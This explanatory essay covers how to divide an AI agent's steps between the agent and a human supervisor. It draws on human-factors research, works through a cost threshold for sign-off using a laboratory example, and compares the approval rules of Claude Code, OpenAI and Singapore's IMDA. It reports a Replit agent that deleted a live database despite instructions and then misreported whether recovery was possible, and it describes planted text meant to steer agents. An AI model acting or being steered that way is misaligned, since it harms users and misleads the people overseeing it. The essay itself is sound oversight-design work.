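# Dividing safety-critical and routine sub-actions between an AI agent and a human supervisor

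## What does it mean to divide a task between an AI agent and a human supervisor?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking a series of steps, such as looking something up, running a command, sending a message or moving a robot arm, and choosing each next step based on the result. Agents are now usually built around a large language model. A human supervisor is the person who is responsible for the task and can approve, stop, correct or take over what the agent does. Most tasks contain steps of very different kinds, so dividing a task means deciding which steps the agent takes alone, which it holds until the supervisor approves, and which the supervisor does by hand. A sub-action is a step that one can assign, approve or refuse separately. A sign-off is an explicit approval that must come before a sub-action takes effect.

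Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the problem of dividing tasks between people and machines function allocation. They have argued about it since the early 1950s, when considering air traffic control, undersea vehicles, chemical plants and cockpits.

### A laboratory example

Suppose a biologist supervises an agent that does an afternoon's bench work. The agent controls a small liquid-handling robot and has an account with a supplier. It reads the inventory, relabels a rack of samples under a new numbering scheme, pipettes 5 microlitres from each tube into a test plate, heats a vessel, orders a reagent that is running low and finally discards the original samples to free the rack. Approving every step would save the biologist little work, and approving none would mean she learns of mistakes only from their consequences, so she has to choose which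 steps need her approval. She could easily choose badly, because people often confuse three largely unrelated properties of a step.

A sub-action is safety-critical if its failure can cause serious harm to people, property or essential data. Discarding the original tubes is safety-critical because they may be the only material from which anyone could repeat the measurements, even though tipping a rack into a bin requires little precision from the robot.

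Pipetting is the reverse case. It is a precision sub-action, meaning one that needs fine accuracy of position, force or value, whether or not failure would be dangerous. Five microlitres is roughly a tenth of a drop, and being off by one microlitre is a 20 percent error. But a badly filled well does very little harm, because the robot can fill another as long as the tube holds more.

Most people would call relabelling routine, meaning a frequent, familiar step whose errors do little harm if someone notices and undoes them. Suppose the agent skips one tube, so every later label goes on the wrong tube, one place too far along. Each tube still has a valid, legible label, the pipetting goes well, and the instrument gives correct readings, but most of those readings are recorded under the wrong sample. While the original samples exist, the biologist can retest them and correct the records. Once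 they are discarded she cannot, so an error that was easy to fix at the second step has become irreparable by the sixth, although nothing else went wrong in between.

| Sub-action | Safety-critical? | Demands precision? | How an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | No | No | A bottle is missing when someone goes for it |
| Relabel the rack | Only if nobody notices the error | No | Perhaps never, since the labels look normal |
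| Pipette 5 microlitres | Rarely | Yes | Odd readings, if the plate includes control samples |
| Heat the vessel | Yes | Somewhat | Quickly, from a thermometer or an alarm |
| Order the reagent | No | No | On the invoice or at delivery |
| Discard the originals | Yes | No | When someone needs a tube, which is too late |

A designer who equates "delicate" with "dangerous" would have the biologist approve every movement of the pipette and let the relabelling through without a look. (The threshold for sign-off depends on further properties too, such as whether anyone can undo the step.)

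### Sharing, supervising and trading control

Sign-off is only one way of combining a person with a machine. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared control, in which human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) still build on this distinction in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A modern car offers examples of both, and of supervisory control, in which the machine performs the whole task while a person watches and corrects it.

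Lane-keeping assistance is shared control. Cimolino and Graham (2022) point out in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that the driver's hands and a motor can move the same steering wheel at once, so an arbitration rule has to determine how the car responds to the two inputs. The driver is in supervisory control when a feature drives the car along the highway from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver watches the road and stands ready to intervene. Automatic emergency braking is traded control because the driver controls the car until the system detects an emergency, overrides the driver, and stops the car.

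Researchers use the terms supervision, shared control and traded control inconsistently. De Winter and colleagues treat supervision as what the human does during the machine's turn, and so as a part of traded control. Cimolino and Graham, who surveyed 55 systems, count Tesla's highway feature as shared control. De Winter and colleagues object to this kind of usage, complaining that writers apply the term to any imperfect automation with a human nearby. Both groups agree that advice alone is not shared control. Cimolino and Graham give the example of a map application that suggests a destination from the user's calendar but never touches the controls. It is useful to name supervision separately because watching a machine work is a different job from doing the work, and a person may be good at one and bad at the other.

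A single task can also be divided. In one case that de Winter and colleagues describe, a driver shares the steering with a motorised wheel while trading control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. In the laboratory, if the biologist guided the robot's arm by hand while the robot filtered out her tremor, as some surgical robots do for surgeons, the two would share the pipetting. If the agent ran the whole afternoon while she followed it on a screen, she would have supervisory control. If it stopped before the last step and she emptied the rack herself, they would have traded control. Sign-off fits none of these descriptions exactly, because she does more than watch, but the agent carries out the action she releases.

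### From Fitts's list to levels and stages

The first well-known attempt at a general rule dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an 84-page report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It contained a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint and defend. Six statements name what people did better than the machines of the day:

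- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

The other five name what machines did better:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- doing repetitive, routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
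- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the human. In the laboratory, this gives a reasonable first division of the task. The robot pipettes and relabels, while the biologist decides whether to discard samples, since that requires judging whether anyone still needs them. But the list compares only competence. It omits how serious an error would be and whether anyone would see it, so relabelling goes to the machine as routine work without its particular danger being examined.

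The entries have also aged. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven may no longer hold, and they mention machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning that computers now perform. Fitts and his co-authors had cautioned that they could not foresee what machines people would one day build, and by 1962 Fitts was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a scientific theory because it is simple and describes fairly well which functions people automate. They may be right, but a designer also needs to know whether those allocations were wise, and the theory does not address that.

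Sheridan and Verplank replaced the choice between human and machine with a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the biologist gets no help with the reagent order. At level 2 the agent sets out all the options, at level 3 a few of them, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it places the recommended order if she approves, which is sign-off as defined above. At level 6 it places the order unless she vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward the agent acts first. It always informs her afterwards at level 7, only if she asks at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores her altogether. If she doesn't respond, the agent holds the order at level 5 but places it at level 6.

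A single scale of automation still treats "ordering the reagent" as one action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided each function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They gave each stage its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and proposed that designers choose the levels by their consequences for human performance, including workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

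Dividing the discard into these four stages shows more precisely who does what. The agent can scan the rack to see which tubes are there (acquisition) and match them against the finished results (analysis). The biologist decides what to discard (decision), and the robot then tips those tubes into the waste (action). The decision stage has a low level of automation, while the other three have a high level.

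Critics have objected to all of these scales. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single line from human control to computer automation makes designers believe that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes separate axes for the two and cites surgical robots, which are highly automated yet give the surgeon finer control over the incision. He also gives an example of excessive automation, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, the manual did not describe it, and the pilots were not trained to override it.

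Shneiderman extends the complaint to the four stages, which he reads as still implying that full automation is the goal. This criticism seems to me weaker against the four stages than against the ten levels. Choosing a separate setting for each stage doesn't favour the top setting, and an agent that gathers and checks the evidence on every tube may well leave the biologist with more control over the discard than she had before. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a different doubt. They agree with their fellow researcher Kaber that models like this one, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how operators of complex systems actually behave.

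### Bainbridge's objection to fixed lists

Any fixed list of functions makes it easy to assume that giving one to the machine leaves the human's other functions unchanged. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) showed why that assumption is wrong, using examples from process plants and flight decks.

She begins with the tasks that designers leave to operators. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly with watching that the automation works and taking over when it does not, and nobody chose these tasks because they make a sensible job.

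Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may make the process oscillate around its target, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault or clumsy handling is the cause. The operator also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the plant's state that people build by controlling it. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that understanding. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than routine operation from an operator who is out of practice.

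People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more variables, even an attentive person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable.

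Bainbridge therefore agrees with earlier writers that it is "no longer sufficient" to give man and machine the tasks each does best. This method doesn't address how the two will work together, or how the human will stay skilled and motivated enough to do the remaining tasks.

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog essay, extends her argument to AI agents that do office work while a human operator monitors them, and the same argument applies to the laboratory. When the biologist relabelled the rack herself, she handled every tube and would have noticed one that was skipped or nearly empty. If the agent does the relabelling and pipetting and she only approves the discard, she sees just a list of tube numbers and a request to approve. She no longer gets the knowledge from the routine steps that she used to judge the discard, even though the division is close to ideal by Fitts's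 standards, with routine work for the machine and judgement for the human.

The evidence for this long-standing argument is patchy. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental proof that automation erodes skill, partly because a proper test would have to keep one group of operators from using the automation for a long time. In an older laboratory study, people who had to hold a model plane level performed worse for about the first fifteen minutes after a break of one to two years. Other work suggests that people retain tracking skills of this sort well but forget step-by-step procedures more readily, which is a concern for bench work. Against the argument, several driving studies found that automation improved drivers' awareness of the road when they had a motive to stay attentive.

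The studies Bainbridge cites also had mixed results. In one, computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. The half-hour limit applies to continuously watching a quiet display, which is different from responding to an agent that halts and asks a question. I expect the loss of working knowledge to carry over to agents more directly than the limit on attention.

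De Winter and Dodou show that Fitts's group had already urged "great caution" in its 1951 report about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. The group also foresaw that pilots would lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot. One possible arrangement it listed was semi-automatic control, in which humans perform the critical functions. This is close to what the biologist is trying to set up.

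Some later writers concluded that it was a mistake to ask which tasks should go to people and which to machines. In a 2002 paper that de Winter and Dodou discuss, Dekker and Woods advised developers to work instead on making automated systems good team players. De Winter and Dodou reply that thinking about teamwork is useful but does not settle whether to automate a given function. Their reply seems right for AI agents, because the software must either carry out the discard or wait, and somebody has to write the rule that determines which it does.

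*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews robotic systems that don't fix the division of tasks in advance, but adjust who leads and who assists from moment to moment, according to how informative and reliable the human's and the robot's inputs are. This addresses the objection that lists are static, but the human must still know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, a condition Bainbridge took from the earliest experiments with such schemes. If a biologist's agent relabels the rack on some days and leaves it to her on others, she has to remember who was responsible for it that day when the request to discard arrives.

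## Which properties of a sub-action decide whether it needs sign-off?

A step needs sign-off when the harm a reviewer would probably prevent outweighs the trouble of asking her. For a given step, both depend on how much damage an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how far it would spread, whether anyone authorised the step, how often the agent gets such steps wrong, how much harm a delay would do, and whether the reviewer knows something the agent does not.

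### Severity, reversibility and reach

Severity is the size of the loss if a step goes wrong and nobody corrects it. The laboratory wastes a few dollars if the biologist's agent orders the wrong size of reagent bottle, but someone may get burned if it overheats a vessel. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of the range. The company had its model Claude rate the risk of tool calls (single uses of a program or service) by its customers' agents from 1 to 10. Automated checks of a computer system's health averaged 1.1, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, one of the highest scores, though some of these actions may have been simulations.

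Reversibility depends on whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how hard that would be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, contrasts reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. The command alone doesn't always show whether an action is reversible. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. Some actions are also reversible only for a limited time. The biologist, for example, can cancel the reagent order only until the supplier ships it.

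Irreversible steps may be fairly rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, so requiring approval for every irreversible call would interrupt the agent about once every 125 calls. But nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version, so the share is probably higher in a laboratory or hospital.

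Reach is the number of people or systems that a step affects. A wrong label on one rack is a local problem. If the agent also uploads the results to a database that a dozen laboratories consult, someone has to find every copy and warn everyone who relied on it, so both the harm and the work of fixing it grow. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, ranks an effect on another party above even an irreversible effect on the agent's own user. That order suits the attacks for which he designed the scale, where a typical harm is sending a private document to a stranger. For ordinary mistakes it can give odd results, since discarding irreplaceable samples would rank below sending an outsider a mistaken calendar invitation. The decision about sign-off therefore has to multiply severity by reach rather than use reach alone.

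### Authority, error and delay

A step can be correct and still unauthorised. IMDA counts an action as unauthorised if it is outside the agent's permitted scope, such as when the agent proceeds without an approval that an instruction or company policy requires. For example, the biologist's agent might order the right reagent from a supplier that her university has barred.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more serious case. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, so an agent's word on whether a step is reversible is not enough to decide whether the step needs sign-off.

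The software should refuse a step that someone has already forbidden, rather than ask for sign-off. Sign-off is better suited to steps that nobody has ruled on and steps where the earlier permission is out of date. For example, if the biologist said in the morning to discard the rack at five o'clock, but the readings since then look odd, the software needs her sign-off again before discarding it.

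The agent's chance of error depends on its evidence as well as its ability. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects for one of three known reasons: a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A small classifier using the robot's force sensors identified the right cause 99 percent of the time, while no classifier using camera images did better than 55 percent.

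Designers have to measure this chance, because the agent may not know it. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models the camera images, and the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some models often chose the answer "cannot be determined", which looked like caution. But in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way, moving that answer from the end of the list to the beginning cut its share from between 78 and 100 percent to 6 percent or less. These were fairly small models, and larger ones may judge themselves better, but a designer would have to test that too.

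Sometimes a delay would do too much harm for the agent to ask first. If the vessel is overheating, the agent should cut the heat at once and tell the biologist afterwards. More often a delay only leaves the agent idle, and it can use that time to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search, work or put a question to a person who isn't always available. In one worked case, the best policy is to ask immediately if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The person's availability also matters. If she has a one-in-four chance of being free in any given period, the agent will wait four periods on average for a reply.

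### What the person knows

Suppose a collaborator called the biologist this morning and asked for half of the original tubes, and the biologist hasn't written this down. The agent can match every tube against a finished result, find nothing wrong, and still be about to destroy tubes that the collaborator needs.

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat private information of this kind as a reason for an agent to call on a person, separate from her abilities and authority. This reason seems to be common. When people interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Anthropic doesn't separate context from corrections, so the share that reflects private knowledge alone is unknown.

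Sign-off is more valuable when the supervisor knows facts that would reveal an error but aren't in the agent's records. The agent is then more likely to be wrong than one would estimate from its records, and the supervisor can easily catch the error if the request reminds her of what she knows. The question "Does anyone still need these 48 tubes?" is more likely to remind her of the phone call than a button marked "Approve".

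### Horvitz on acting, asking and doing nothing

The simplest way to use these properties is a checklist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent turn to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. A programmer can write this in one line, but because any one condition is enough to require sign-off, the properties can't offset each other. The agent would have to ask before sending a thank-you note, because sending it is irreversible. It could relabel the rack without asking, even if nobody would notice wrong labels, because it is confident, the labels cost nothing and anyone can change them back.

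*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to weigh such considerations against each other. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut could do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

Acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing when g × B exceeds (1 − g) × H. Here g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, B is how much better off she is if the program acts when she wants it to, and H is how much worse off she is if it acts when she does not. The condition holds when g exceeds H / (H + B), so if an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure that she wants it.

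The program can also ask the user before acting. A needless question usually bothers her less than a needless appointment, but asking is worse than just making an appointment she wants. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds for the probability that she wants the appointment. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

These thresholds change with the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action is more disruptive, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. It can act on weaker evidence if she is in a hurry, because doing nothing is then worse for her. Designers and users can also set the thresholds by hand, though Horvitz points out that they are then assuming certain harms and benefits without stating them.

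Robotics researchers still use this three-way choice. *CATWAY* (2026) lets a robot execute a command, ask about it or refuse it, and the robot asks if there is a tie. Under one set of penalties in the paper's proofs, when a command can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should stop and ask once the chance that the command is unsafe reaches 1 in 19.

LookOut was uncertain about what its user wanted, and she could tell it with near certainty. The biologist's agent has a clear task but may be about to do it wrongly, and a person who reviews the step can miss the mistake. The rule for sign-off therefore has to account for the chance that the reviewer is wrong.

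### A threshold for sign-off

The quantities are:

- p, the chance that the step is wrong
- L, the loss if the error stands
- r, the cost of repairing the error if someone notices it in time
- v, the chance that someone does notice it in time
- q, the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of wrong steps that she stops at sign-off
- c, the cost of asking, which includes her attention and any delay

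If the agent acts alone, it makes an error with probability p. With probability v someone notices in time and pays r for the repair. Otherwise the laboratory suffers the full loss L. The expected loss from acting alone is

p × [v r + (1 − v) L].

If the agent asks first, the laboratory pays c every time, whether or not anything is wrong. The reviewer stops a share q of the errors, so a share 1 − q of the expected loss remains. The agent should ask when the loss that sign-off removes is greater than the cost of asking:

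q × p × [v r + (1 − v) L] > c.

This assumes that rejecting a wrong step creates no further work, although somebody usually has to redo it. It also assumes that reviewers never reject correct steps.

In this invented example, p = 0.02, L = $10,000, r = $50, c = $2 and q = 0.9 for both relabelling the rack and discarding the originals. A barcode scanner checks every new label against the inventory, so v = 0.999 for the relabelling. Nobody can repair a mistaken discard, so noticing it doesn't help and v is effectively zero.

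| | Relabel, with a barcode scanner | Discard the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one error | 0.999 × $50 + 0.001 × $10,000 = $59.95 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss if the agent acts alone | 0.02 × $59.95 ≈ $1.20 | 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 |
| Loss that sign-off removes | 0.9 × $1.20 ≈ $1.08 | 0.9 × $200 = $180 |
| Cost of asking | $2 | $2 |
| Result | The agent acts alone | The agent asks |

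The biologist can only guess at most of these numbers, but the result for the discard is robust to errors in them. Acting alone would be the better choice only if the agent made fewer than about one mistake in 4,500 discards. The result for relabelling is much less secure, because an error rate of 3.7 percent would reverse it, and losing the scanner could too.

Dropping the simplifications changes little here. Suppose the biologist also wrongly rejects one correct discard in ten, and each mistaken rejection costs $30 because the rack stays full for another day. That adds 0.98 × 0.1 × $30, or about $3, to the cost of asking, compared with a saving of $180. For relabelling, any such addition strengthens the case for letting the agent act without sign-off.

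Pathak and Krishna apply the same kind of reasoning to their robot, with retries as the unit. A repair counts as 1 retry, plus 10 more if it is wrong, and a question to a person counts as 3. The simulated person answers correctly 80 percent of the time, unhelpfully 15 percent and wrongly 5 percent. With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 59 percent likely to be right. At 40 percent, the expected total is 7.0 retries for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80 percent the totals are 3.0 and 4.8. If a question counts as 6 retries, the threshold falls to 24 percent, and if it counts as 10, the robot should never ask. The models the researchers tested asked at about the same rate when a question counted as few retries as when it counted as many. For agents like these, designers need to calculate the threshold outside the model and build it into the software.

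When asking is expensive, the rule can also lead the agent to take an alarming risk. Suppose the discard comes up at three in the morning, and waking the biologist would cost $250 in lost sleep and goodwill. Sign-off still saves only $180, so the agent would go ahead without asking, despite a 2 percent chance of destroying irreplaceable samples. The sensible course is usually Horvitz's remaining option of doing nothing, which here means leaving the rack alone until morning.

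*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a further safeguard for agents that act on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a severe loss is below a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 percent, the laboratory agent could not discard the originals without asking, however disruptive it was to wake someone.

### The same command in a different place

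A command to empty a database table is harmless in a test system, where programmers try things out on copies, but destructive in a live one. One could object that a rule that assigns a single loss to each kind of command is bound to be too strict for test systems or too lax for live ones.

This objection is right about lists of commands, but the threshold doesn't need a list because its L is the loss from a particular step, on a particular target, at a particular moment. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for programmers, bases risk on where the agent applies a change, how easily someone can reverse it, and how quickly it affects users. In its example of two edits to text files, changing a project's README, the page that introduces the project, has minimal impact, while changing its workflow files affects the whole process that tests and releases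 the software.

A more serious problem is that the agent may be wrong about which system it is in. Suppose it believes it is in the test system, emptying the live table would cost $10,000, and the other figures stay as before. It should ask unless the chance that it is in the live system is below about 1 in 4,500. A folder name would rarely justify that much confidence. It is safer to give the agent a password that works only in the test system, and Yan and colleagues likewise regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

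Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context to need a person's confirmation. For example, "clear the rack" is ambiguous if there are two racks on the bench.

### Harmless steps that add up

A deeper problem is that someone who judges steps one at a time could approve every step in a harmful sequence. An agent with a $500 spending limit can place twenty orders of $400 each. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps reorder far too much stock or too little. In the laboratory, skipping a single tube did no lasting damage until the discard made the error permanent.

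The best reply is to calculate each quantity with the rest of the sequence in mind. Spending limits should apply to running totals. The loss from a labelling error should include its cost once the originals are gone, which is why L was $10,000 for both steps in the worked example. The chance that a discard is wrong should include the chance of an earlier error. If each of the five steps before it had an independent 2 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be nearly 10 percent. The request to discard should therefore show the biologist what happened at the earlier steps, as well as a list of tubes.

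The value of p should also change during a task. Yan and colleagues examined records of coding agents at work and 950 benchmark runs in which agents faced competing goals and constraints. In both, statistical models predicted later errors better when they took earlier ones into account. They call these results exploratory, and their labels for the errors in the coding records are provisional. If one visible mistake raised the chance of the next from 2 to 10 percent, sign-off on the scanned relabelling would save $5.40 instead of $1.08, so the agent should start asking for it.

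This reply works only for sequences that somebody has foreseen, and the others are hard to notice. Owiredu-Ashley gave three leading AI models step-by-step accounts of agents' actions and asked them to grade the harm. All three missed every case in which one harmful action led to a worse one, and graded it by a single action. His tests contained few such cases, but a human reviewer with a queue of separate requests sees less of the sequence than those models did.

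### Approvals that someone owes

Suppose the tubes hold tissue that patients donated, and the hospital requires the investigator in charge to sign for its disposal. An agent that never made a mistake would still need her signature. But p = 0 for that agent, so the formula gives asking a benefit of zero, no matter how large L is.

The threshold should cover only approvals that are a matter of choice. Counting every unsigned disposal as wrong, so that p = 1, gives the right answer, but only because it assumes that the signature is necessary. Tang and colleagues list explicit responsibility as a separate reason for involving a person, and IMDA includes actions that may trigger legal liability among those that may need approval. A designer should identify the approvals owed to patients, a court or an employer, require those unconditionally, and apply the arithmetic to the rest.

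The list of sub-actions that need sign-off should be short, because a supervisor can be responsible for a step without approving it beforehand. The head of a laboratory is responsible for thousands of pipetting steps she never sees, because she chose the method, can inspect the records, and can stop the work. If she had to sign off on each step, she would soon be signing without reading.

Even when a signature is compulsory, it matters how often the signer catches mistakes. An investigator who has neither the information nor the time to refuse a request does not protect the tissue, although the hospital can still blame her if something goes wrong. The request should include the test results and any labelling errors, and the tubes should stay in the rack until she signs.

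## Where do agent products and official guidance draw the line today?

Companies that build agents sort steps into a few tiers by type and give each tier its own rule. They rarely estimate the loss from each step. The tier names vary, but most schemes distinguish reading, reversible changes, messages or payments to outsiders, and changes that are irreversible or need special access rights.

The table compares three schemes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the automatic mode of Claude Code. OpenAI's *Computer use* advises developers on when agents that operate websites and desktop programs should ask the user for confirmation. The last column applies the triggers for human approval in IMDA's framework, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list them in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

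| Tier | Claude Code in auto mode | OpenAI's advice to developers | IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | No check, except that the first read outside the project folder prompts the user | No confirmation for reading, but logging in to a site needs the user's earlier permission | Approval only if the stakes are high, the behaviour is unusual, or the user has set a boundary |
| Reversible changes | No check on most edits inside the project folder | Earlier permission is enough for moving, renaming or uploading files | As for reading |
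| Messages and payments to outsiders | A second model checks the step and blocks sensitive details that the user did not authorise for that recipient | The agent asks immediately before each one | Approval if the stakes are high or the step is irreversible |
| Irreversible or privileged changes | The second model blocks many of these unless the user has asked for the specific action | The agent asks immediately before deleting data or changing access, and the user completes a password change | Approval |

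All three schemes would probably stop the biologist's agent before it discarded the original tubes. They would probably let it relabel the rack, because labels are easy to change back and none of the schemes has a criterion for whether anyone would notice a mistake.

### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In accept-edits mode, it can change files in the project folder without asking. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes changes, but normally doesn't edit files until the user approves a plan. In don't-ask mode, meant for unattended runs, it refuses nearly every action that would otherwise prompt the user. In bypass mode, it skips almost all checks.

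The sixth is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews steps in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for individual and team subscribers. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual.

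These modes sort steps by location as much as by reversibility. Accept-edits mode, for example, approves the command that deletes files if the files are in the project folder. That is reasonable if the folder is under version control, but version control can't restore a file that was never committed to it.

In auto mode, each action goes through a fixed order of checks. The user's rules come first, and they can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. Reads and ordinary edits in the project folder then go ahead. Nearly everything else, chiefly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network operations, goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

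Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's original design. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not Claude's commentary or the results of the commands. Anthropic withholds the commentary because Claude might wrongly argue that the user had already approved a step. It withholds the results because a web page or file can contain text that an attacker planted to steer the model.

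This protection leaves the classifier with less evidence. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. The classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. A similar classifier monitoring the biologist's agent would have the same problem with "discard rack 12", because the inventory showing what is in rack 12 would be among the withheld results. Anthropic has since made some exceptions. For instance, before running a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier.

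By default, the classifier blocks the agent from changing live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting access rights, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, merging code that no human has approved, and disabling tests that guard security. Anthropic revises the list as it gains experience. The earlier engineering article listed sending code straight to a project's main branch as a blocked action, but the current documentation allows it unless the content breaks another rule.

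A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let Claude overwrite a project's shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. No approval in conversation lets Claude send code or secrets outside the organisation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier is weakest at judging consent. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that in most cases it had detected the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission.

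After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on with the rest of the task. If the classifier returns no decision, Claude Code refuses the action. Anthropic reports that in the company's own tests the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

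### When OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI's guide sorts risky steps into three levels of confirmation. At the strictest level, the user must take over, as with the last step of changing a password or getting past a browser's security warning. At the next level, the agent asks immediately before it deletes data, changes who has access to something, installs newly downloaded software, sends or posts anything on the user's behalf, or completes a payment. This level also covers medical-care actions, which presumably include renewing a prescription. At the lowest level, permission in the original request is enough, for example to upload a file or accept a website's "are you sure?" warning.

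Under the guide, the agent should also do as much safe work as it can and ask only when the next action is risky, explaining what it will do and what the risk is. It can combine several well-defined steps in one request if they are about to happen, but not vague future ones. Private data is an exception because the agent must ask before typing it into a form, since OpenAI counts the typing itself as sending the data.

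Only the user's instructions count as permission. If the biologist's agent opened an email that read "please confirm your standing order", the email would not authorise a purchase, however official it looked.

This guide differs from auto mode in how long permission lasts. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent asks before a payment even if the user requested that purchase an hour ago, which protects her if the price or her plans have changed. In auto mode, a request that is specific enough can count as approval, which avoids an interruption but assumes she still wants what she requested.

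OpenAI's products follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company has withdrawn the product of that name and directs users to ChatGPT Work. Learn Prompting's *ChatGPT Can Book and Browse While Signed In As You* reports that ChatGPT Work stops for approval before actions such as submitting a form, making a purchase or changing settings. For apps that people connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says a step may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. ChatGPT may also refuse such a request instead of showing a prompt.

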